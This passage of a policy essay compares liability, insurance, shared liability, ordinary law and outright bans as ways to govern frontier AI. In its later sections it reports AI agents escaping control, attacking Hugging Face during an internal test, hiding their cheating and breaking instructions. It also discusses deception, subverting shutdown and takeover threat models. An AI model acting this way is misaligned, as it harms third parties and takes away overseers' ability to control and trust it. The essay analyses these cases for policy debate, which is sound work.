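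The logic is sound, but the method works only if revealing accidents are common enough relative to catastrophes. If they had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the damages for each would need to be $9.8 trillion, more than five times the developer's value. In this example, the method fails when there are fewer than about 56 such accidents for every catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this limit, saying that 1,000 of these "warning shots" per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that ten would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he would consider a form of licensing that requires approval before release, as with new drugs.

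The developer would also be rewarded for preventing small accidents even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Halving the chance of the small accidents alone would save it $4.9 billion, almost as much as halving the chance of both. Training a model to avoid embarrassing failures might well be easier than making it safe. The developer would also have a $980 billion incentive to keep a near miss out of court.

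A judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $98 billion, but it is hard to see how expert witnesses could settle what the true risk was. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. A near miss might injure only a handful of people, so an award within that limit would be far below $98 billion. Legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but ordinary legislation could not remove the constitutional limit.

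### How American reactor owners share the cost of an accident

Congress faced the problem of unpayable damages in the 1950s, when utilities and their suppliers would not build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the industry pays and arranges for that money in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current amounts.

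| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers, funded by the site owner's premiums | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| **Limit on the industry's liability** | | **About $16.3 billion** |
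| Anything above the limit | Congress decides whether and how to pay | No fixed amount |

If a reactor accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay the first $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors would cover the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the money would take more than four years.

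The law also makes it easier for victims to claim. Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences. The largest payout so far, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost at once. No accident has reached the retrospective layer, so it remains untested.

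This design works well for compensating victims of a moderate accident, but it does much less to encourage owners to take care. The average premium for a whole site was about $1.5 million in 2025, and the retrospective charge is the same for the best-run American reactor as for the worst. Weil argues that a cap like this makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate people, and he would not copy it for AI. American reactor owners have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of losing an expensive plant and the regulator's power to shut them down.

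The Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The service calculates that Price-Anderson's limit for a similar American accident, with three reactors releasing radiation at one site, would be $47.8 billion, or about half that amount. The full cost of the disaster is higher. Enerdata's *Fukushima disaster related-costs soar to US$188bn (Japan)* reported that the Japanese government's 2016 estimate was 21.5 trillion yen, then $188 billion. That estimate includes 8 trillion yen for dismantling the plant, which the comparison leaves out because Price-Anderson's limit applies to claims from the public.

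Japan does not cap a reactor operator's liability, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could not pay what it owed after the Fukushima disaster, and the state had to advance the money. By 2022 the total spent had reached 12.1 trillion yen, including 7.1 trillion in damages to people affected, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). In November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the state would recover its advances in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The auditors also warned that dismantling the plant could cost considerably more than planned, according to Ziegler's *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (2026).

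### Insurers as regulators

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear power. Trout proposes a special regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. It has four parts:

- Strict liability, because developers can prevent such harm more cheaply than anyone else.
- Exclusive liability, so that the developer alone pays and insurers face fewer lawsuits.
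- A cap on liability, because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive.
- Compulsory insurance.

Compulsory insurance would help when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes, and also when it underestimates the danger. The companies that push ahead fastest may be those that underestimate the danger most, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the value of the prize. An optimistic executive can ignore a possible future lawsuit but would still have to pay this year's insurance premium.

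Trout also expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work. They would have too few past disasters to set prices from statistics, so they would need to study how a catastrophe could happen and inspect the companies they insure. Competing insurers usually hesitate to fund safety research that benefits their rivals, but for a risk this large they would have to pool their money, and the pool would keep the benefit of any research it funded. American reactors are insured in roughly this way. One pool writes all the nuclear liability insurance, employs specialist engineers to inspect plants, and makes recommendations to their owners. A separate insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join an industry body that reviews their reactors.

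The most important condition here, which Shavell identified, is that the insurer can see how careful a client is and charge accordingly. Compulsory insurance then leads the client to take the right amount of care. Otherwise it can make things worse. A utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy may stop paying for extra inspections that its insurer never notices, because it no longer has its own $200 million at stake. In the basic model, a fully insured firm whose insurer can't observe its care takes no care at all. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that the benefit depends on what insurers can observe.

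A nuclear insurer can inspect pumps, maintenance records and operator training, and knows how each affects the chance of a meltdown. An AI insurer could check whether a developer protects its model weights and isolates its tests. But it would struggle to price the risk that a model has goals its developer didn't intend, because the developer can't measure that risk either. Compulsory insurance therefore has the same problem as licensing, except that an underwriter has to judge the risk instead of a regulator.

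Deciding what an insurance policy covers is harder for AI than for nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which treats the layered nuclear system as a possible model, warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but if a criminal uses an AI model to help plan a cyberattack, people could argue for years about whether the model caused it.

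The liability cap also needs rethinking. Trout suggests that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would mostly reduce how much they do. Trout also says the cap should be well above what the liable company could pay by itself. These two aims conflict for a developer worth $1.75 trillion, which could pay much more than $200 billion. A $200 billion cap would cut its expected payment in the earlier example from $175 million to $20 million. Trout sets the cap with insurable catastrophes in mind and leaves larger ones to a government backstop, so the proposal isn't meant to solve the $100 trillion case. Trout also describes insurance as a complement to regulation. The nuclear record isn't evidence that insurance alone would be enough, because every insured reactor also had a licence and government inspectors.

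So far, insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from companies' liability policies. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can handle a large loss at one client, but one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of clients on the same day.

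Specialist insurers already sell policies against failures of AI products, typically with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the arrangement said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million required for a single nuclear site. If a law required developers to have cover for a worldwide catastrophe, no insurer could currently provide it, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

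Insurance could still work for AI despite the exclusions. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, and a specialist policy from American Nuclear Insurers closely matches the gap this leaves. American insurers formed pools to cover reactors in 1956, the year before the Price-Anderson Act, which then required owners to carry the roughly $60 million of cover that the pools were already offering.

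### Making rivals share the bill

The retrospective layer of Price-Anderson gives every reactor owner a stake in the safety of the other owners' reactors. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes something similar for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay the full damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

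Friedman's closest models are the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. He expects developers to respond by watching one another, agreeing on outside audits and sharing safety tools. Today, a developer that invents a good way to detect deception in AI models has little financial reason to give it away. If it might have to pay for a rival's disaster, it would want the rival to have the tool. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so Friedman would add an explicit exemption.

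A developer may take more risks if others share the cost, so Friedman would normally make it spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He is less sure when the failing company is close to a major safety advance, or when its staff and models might end up with someone less careful. He also points out that victims who don't get compensated already bear some of the cost. His scheme would shift that cost to companies better able to reduce the risk.

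Pooling helps, but it still leaves most of the expected harm uncovered. If the $1.75 trillion developer had four rivals worth $1.5 trillion each, the industry could pay $7.75 trillion. That would raise the expected payment from $175 million to $775 million, still under 8% of the $10 billion of expected harm. The rivals would bear all of the extra $600 million, so the developer making the decision would have no more to lose than before. The scheme therefore depends on its competitors finding out about dangerous work and having some way to stop it.

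The formula for dividing the bill is also crude because it relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size. A large, careful developer could therefore owe more than a reckless newcomer. A better formula would need some measure of how safe each company's models are. Still, Friedman's proposal would be easy to combine with insurance or licensing, and victims would get more money than under present law.

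### When the developer doesn't believe in the risk

Even if every developer could pay for any harm it caused, liability might fail, because a developer responds to the harm it expects, not the harm a regulator expects. If the government puts the chance of the $100 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 but a developer puts it at 1 in a million, the developer will calculate its expected liability as $100 million instead of $10 billion.

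This disagreement is the main subject of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues, three economists, which compares taxes on AI harm with direct control over releases. In their model, a developer can sell an algorithm to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group, where the results help show how harmful it is. The government can tax the developer after the harm occurs, which works much like liability, or in advance, based on the harm it expects.

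An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers the case where everyone agrees about the risk but a tax can't take more than the developer's revenue. A tax charged after the harm fails both during the trial and at full release, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can pay. A tax charged in advance does better. If the expected harm at full release is larger than the revenue, the tax takes everything the developer would earn, so the developer withdraws the product, which is the right result. But the developer still tests on too many people during the trial, because it wants the information even if it earns nothing, and the capped tax doesn't charge it for all the harm to those exposed.

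When beliefs about the risk differ, a tax charged after the harm fails even if the developer can pay any amount. The government could adjust an advance tax for the developer's optimism, but it would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried. The economists propose a solution that doesn't require knowing what the developer believes: the regulator requires a limited trial of any sufficiently uncertain product, then approves or withdraws it based on the results.

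This is a strong argument against relying on liability alone, but the model's assumptions favor regulation. It measures success by society's beliefs about the risk, so a developer who is more optimistic than society is wrong by definition. If the developer is in fact right and the regulator is too fearful, its rule will block good products. The main version also assumes that the regulator can reverse a release. When it can't, the best policy in the model is to allow only releases whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm, which requires the regulator to estimate both before anyone has used the product.

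The policy conclusion has also changed as the model has developed. The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that combining testing with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap, even for developers with limited ability to pay. The 2026 version still finds that charging for harm works well when developers know much more than officials, both roughly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment.

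### The General Motors ignition switch

The General Motors (GM) ignition switch case tests the assumption that a firm facing a large bill will find the cheap precaution. In 2002 GM approved a switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the key out of position while the car was running, cutting the engine and power steering and disabling the airbags. In 2005 engineers considered a fix costing less than a dollar a car, but the company rejected it as not worth the money. GM did not begin recalling cars for the defect until February 2014, and the recall eventually covered 2.6 million of them.

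GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid out about $595 million in all. The company also paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. Together, those sums are more than 500 times what a one-dollar repair to every recalled car would have cost when the cars were built, so even a company that cared only about profit should have fixed the switch.

GM misunderstood the problem, so it didn't make that calculation. An internal investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas, commissioned by GM, found that staff treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers for years because they didn't realize it also disabled the airbags. The information that would have corrected them was scattered among engineers, lawyers and committees. Liability relies on someone inside the firm adding up the expected harm, and nobody at GM did so correctly, even though the company had a century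 of experience with cars and a steady supply of accident reports. An AI developer facing a new kind of failure would have less experience and fewer reports to draw on.

GM's size also didn't guarantee that it could pay. It went bankrupt in 2009, and the reorganized company argued that the bankruptcy protected it from claims over earlier crashes. In 2016, a federal appeals court rejected that argument as it applied to the ignition-switch claims.

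Regulation also fell short in this case. In 2007, staff at the car safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed an investigation of airbag failures in these cars, but the agency decided against it. A lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, a nurse who was killed in Georgia in 2010, finally exposed the defect. An engineer working for her family's lawyer compared the switch from her car with a newer replacement and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number.

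## The case for ordinary law and gradual adjustment

A lawsuit eventually exposed General Motors' faulty switch, and the company paid, though years late. Some people would govern AI in the same imperfect way, through the courts and existing agencies, and see no need for a body that licenses models. Health regulators would oversee medical AI, road regulators would oversee self-driving cars, and lawmakers would change the law as real harms appeared.

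Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in control.

Opponents of licensing often fail to distinguish three claims: that catastrophe is unlikely, that rules written now would target the wrong thing, and that regulation concentrates power. Any of these can be true without the others. If catastrophe is unlikely but the rules are well targeted, strict regulation mostly wastes money. Regulation that concentrates power could be dangerous even if catastrophe is likely, so someone very afraid of AI might still oppose it.

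### Why there might be time to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: researchers invent better AI methods, companies build products with them, and people slowly change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. Governments can therefore worry less about how fast the models improve, because they can still act at the later stages.

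One reason to expect slow adoption is that products that do well in tests often fail in practice. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, although nobody found this problem until hospitals were using the tool.

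Ordinary businesses are also slow to adopt new technology. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Usage has grown since then.

Competition might push companies to deploy AI recklessly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races have been common, for instance among steamboat and mining companies, but say they end once regulation makes firms bear the cost of poor safety. In their main modern example, the cautious self-driving company Waymo pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and shut down. Even this example of light regulation includes a licence, though it covered running cars on public roads,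 where officials can count the crashes, not training or releasing a model.

Slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who can use a model without first redesigning a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For deliberate misuse, they rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

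A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so a model trained to refuse will either turn away honest users or miss criminals. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the email. Against biological weapons, supporters of this approach would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. They also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have for years worked at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of cyber defence.

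This plan's weakness is that it depends on somebody building the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's efforts on resilience so far "underwhelming", and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They blame a political system in which it is easier to restrict a few companies than to fund and coordinate many agencies. They may be right, but a fair comparison of licensing and resilience should judge both by how a real government would run them.

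### Is catastrophe unlikely?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a probability on catastrophe. They call the risk from misaligned AI (AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user) "speculative", meaning that research might show the risk to be zero. Astronomers faced this kind of uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, and more measurements showed whether it would hit. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of research now would tell us whether one will happen.

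They are also optimistic because people won't trust a system with large tasks until it has behaved well in small ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

The obvious objection is that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they see this as an engineering problem, since developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch deception. If they are wrong, the gradual process of earning trust fails badly, because it gives more power to the systems that are best at deceiving people.

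The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI will stay within these limits. The group expects that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model still can't move a bank's money unless somebody gives it access. This reply is much weaker if the system can break into computers rather than wait for permission. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) adds that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, although it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for other reasons.

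Expert estimates don't settle the matter. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers have no real basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to anyone confident the risk is tiny.

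A low probability does not settle what to do either. Matthew Barnett estimated what a delay would have to achieve in a discussion of Tabarrok (2024), *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent most deaths, roughly that share of the population would die because of a one-year delay. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. Barnett thought a pause might plausibly do this, but was sceptical of people's explanations of how it would help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, thought a well-timed one-year pause would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points.

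Under Barnett's test, a one-year delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, even though catastrophe was already unlikely. So the dispute is as much about whether regulation would reduce the risk as about how large the risk is.

### Would the rules aim at the wrong thing?

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells four short stories about rules that backfire. In one, a safety researcher worries about what a new model can do. Her manager orders her to fix its poor recognition of people with facial tattoos and piercings instead, because the regulator won't approve the model until she does. Congress passed the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her.

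The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this will happen, but the mechanism is plausible. A safety team has limited time and will usually prioritize the tests the law requires.

Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees a similar difficulty in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a pause would forbid an engineer from using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. By default, Lorica would apply existing laws to AI within each industry. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking.

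US encryption policy is one precedent for badly aimed rules. The government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, because it feared criminals would hide their communications. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue for a higher standard of justification when a rule restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law passed by Congress would meet the first two conditions but not the third.

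They direct this argument at the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) discusses whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts their account of its economic effects but thinks its dangers are different, because new abilities emerge that even the developers didn't expect. If he is right, regulating uses has the same problem as regulating models, since officials can't list the uses of an ability that nobody knows about yet.

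Rules about uses can also be crude. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law labelling all AI in hiring "high-risk" could cover both a program that rejects applicants and one that only converts scanned documents into text. They object to crude rules but support requirements for transparency and incident reporting, which would help officials write better rules later. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

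### Would regulation concentrate power?

Maxwell Tabarrok objects that the politicians who would regulate AI have weak reasons to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm foreigners or future generations, because they answer to voters in their own country and may leave office within a few years. A LessWrong user called cousin_it replied that companies care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil in the last season because that would lower the price of the farm. A company's value likewise reflects its expected future income, while a politician has no comparable asset to sell on leaving office.

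This is a good answer to the criticism that companies are short-sighted, but it doesn't address externalities. The farmer protects the soil because the buyer will pay for it, but nobody pays the farmer more for keeping pesticide out of a neighbour's well. Similarly, an AI developer's share price doesn't reflect harm to outsiders unless the developer expects to pay for it, and the price can't fall below zero however large the harm. Tabarrok agrees that firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but doubts that governments will improve them.

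Others in the discussion worried about what governments would do with their new powers. Richard Ngo thought that regulation strong enough to satisfy the most pessimistic people had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. By contrast, Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, thinks advanced AI makes it more likely and supports a pause partly for that reason.

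Kokotajlo replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong. He had considered regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, the most likely outcome. But he thought leaving AI unregulated was worse, and compared regulation to risky surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. At a minimum, he wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. A disclosure requirement would give officials little discretion to abuse, and companies would find it harder to exploit than a licensing requirement.

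Two more stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describe how a licence could favour large companies. In one, officials refuse computing power to a group doing harmless safety research but approve requests from defence contractors, whose needs fit the forms. In the other, a licensing law eliminates the useful open models, and three AI companies come to make more than half of all American goods. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that depending on a few models weakens security, because one flaw exposes everyone, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

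The evidence on this claim is mixed. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the standards body that Hassabis proposed would take industry money. Both are reasons to worry about capture. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control. But California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for the largest developers, which protects small companies. And a handful of companies came to dominate frontier AI without a licensing law, so rejecting licensing wouldn't prevent concentration.

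### What 2026 changed

Events in 2026 weakened the premise that harm arises mainly when people deploy AI. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had used them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

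They also say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They mean this as a criticism of OpenAI, but it is also a problem for their original position. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment, yet it didn't take precautions that were already available. If market pressure doesn't lead companies to take even those precautions, there is a conventional case for requiring them by law.

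Kapoor and Narayanan have also become less confident about cyber defence. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say that by March Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. They now think it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage, and call for urgent action to help defenders.

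The claim that economic change will be slow has held up better. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson still agreed with it in May 2026 because economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But slow economic change is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because an escaped agent could cause harm without anyone adopting it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that dangerous behaviour still appears gradually enough for people to respond. The escaped agents were bad at covering their tracks, and the public found out about them while they were still far from able to cause serious harm. But gradual change helps only if people who can respond hear about it in time. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company gave no public account until the end of July. That account was only partly candid, and outsiders learned in August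 that matters were much worse than it had implied.

Their policy proposals have changed accordingly. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies run themselves. Lorica, though generally cautious about new rules, supports security requirements for training, compulsory reports of serious internal incidents, and independent testers with access to unreleased models. Lorica would model those testers on Underwriters Laboratories, a long-established product-testing organization, rather than on the credit rating agencies, which before the financial crisis took money from the banks whose securities they rated.

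These are all rules for developers, and some apply before a model has any users. They overlap with much of what supporters of licensing want. The main remaining disagreement is whether a government should be able to stop a model before it has harmed anyone.

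## The case for forbidding or capping the most powerful systems

Some people want governments to forbid developers from building the most capable systems, at least for now, rather than only check them before release. They object that licensing, liability and ordinary law each tolerate some disasters. Regulators improved airliner tests after two Comets broke up in flight, and General Motors paid for its faulty switch after more than a hundred people had died. Society could absorb those losses and correct the mistakes.

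### Why trial and error might fail

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or to limit its potential drastically and permanently. He observed that people learned to handle danger through repeated disasters, and his examples include car accidents and Chernobyl. Because an existential disaster happens only once, the usual approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" can't work, and governments have to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

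Suppose each new system in a series has a 1% chance of containing a disastrous flaw. Over 70 systems, the chance of at least one disaster is about 50%. When an airliner crashes, a few hundred people die, investigators find the flaw, and later designs are safer. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the flaw. To keep the total risk over 70 systems below 1%, developers would have to reduce the risk from each to about 1 in 7,000, starting with the first.

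Bostrom's list of possible disasters includes a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom called for foresight and decisive prevention, but he didn't propose a ban. He warned in a footnote that strict rules about the burden of proof can "easily become unreasonably simplistic", a warning that applies to a ban lasting until somebody proves safety.

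His argument also has a gap, because although nobody can learn from extinction, people might learn from smaller failures that come before it. Bostrom himself notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to close this gap in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, but they don't choose its goals. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans then invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart from its training in similarly strange ways, to have no reason to leave people the resources they need, and to win any conflict with them.

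Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly can't repair after launch.

This is a good reason to doubt that developers will learn enough from small failures. It doesn't justify the near-certainty in the book's title, because methods that work on weaker systems might also work on more powerful ones, and nobody has shown that they won't. But someone who thought the chance of extinction was 10% could still support a ban.

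Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor powerful computer chips. They suggest setting the threshold for monitoring as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a shorter statement that attracted much wider support. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

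Stuart Russell, whose case for licensing is very similar, also signed the statement. He said the proposal wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since a licence that no developer can yet obtain amounts to a ban. But the statement also requires public consent, which a reactor licence does not, and it forbids development as well as release.

### The premise that matters most

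The argument for a ban has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe that nobody could undo.
2. It would therefore be reckless to build one just to find out whether it is safe.
3. Nobody can yet show in any other way that such a system would be safe.
4. The benefits of building it now don't justify taking the risk without that evidence.

So nobody should build one until somebody can show that it is safe.

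The argument for a ban depends most on the third premise. If a developer could demonstrate safety in advance, a licensing body could check the demonstration and a ban would be unnecessary.

Leading developers largely accept this premise. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this needs more technical work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that uncertainty about alignment is a reason not to let AI build better AI (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. These companies profit from building powerful models, so their admission that they can't yet guarantee control is fairly strong evidence for the premise.

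The first atomic bomb shows how safety can be demonstrated. Before the test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk given what people knew at the time, although ignition later turned out to be physically impossible. Physicists could at least calculate that the burning air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for showing that a system is safe.

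Still, the lack of a proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. The third premise supports a ban only if the fourth also holds, and that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people value the benefits of going ahead.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned this position into a bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

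The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process for models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

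The ban extends to systems with listed "precursor" traits, as Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), so the government could act before anyone had built a superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill prohibits programs that can subvert shutdown commands. The bill sounds milder in the sponsors' summary, under which the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

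The difference matters because existing models have already done some of these things. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their instructions. If the law forbids the capability, those models may already be illegal. If it only requires developers to remove the capability, OpenAI could retrain the models, but somebody would then have to verify that the capability was gone.

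Even the bill's main definition could cover much more than its name suggests. The October 2025 statement concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill's definition requires only that a system match human performance across a "broad range" of those tasks, which today's best models arguably already do.

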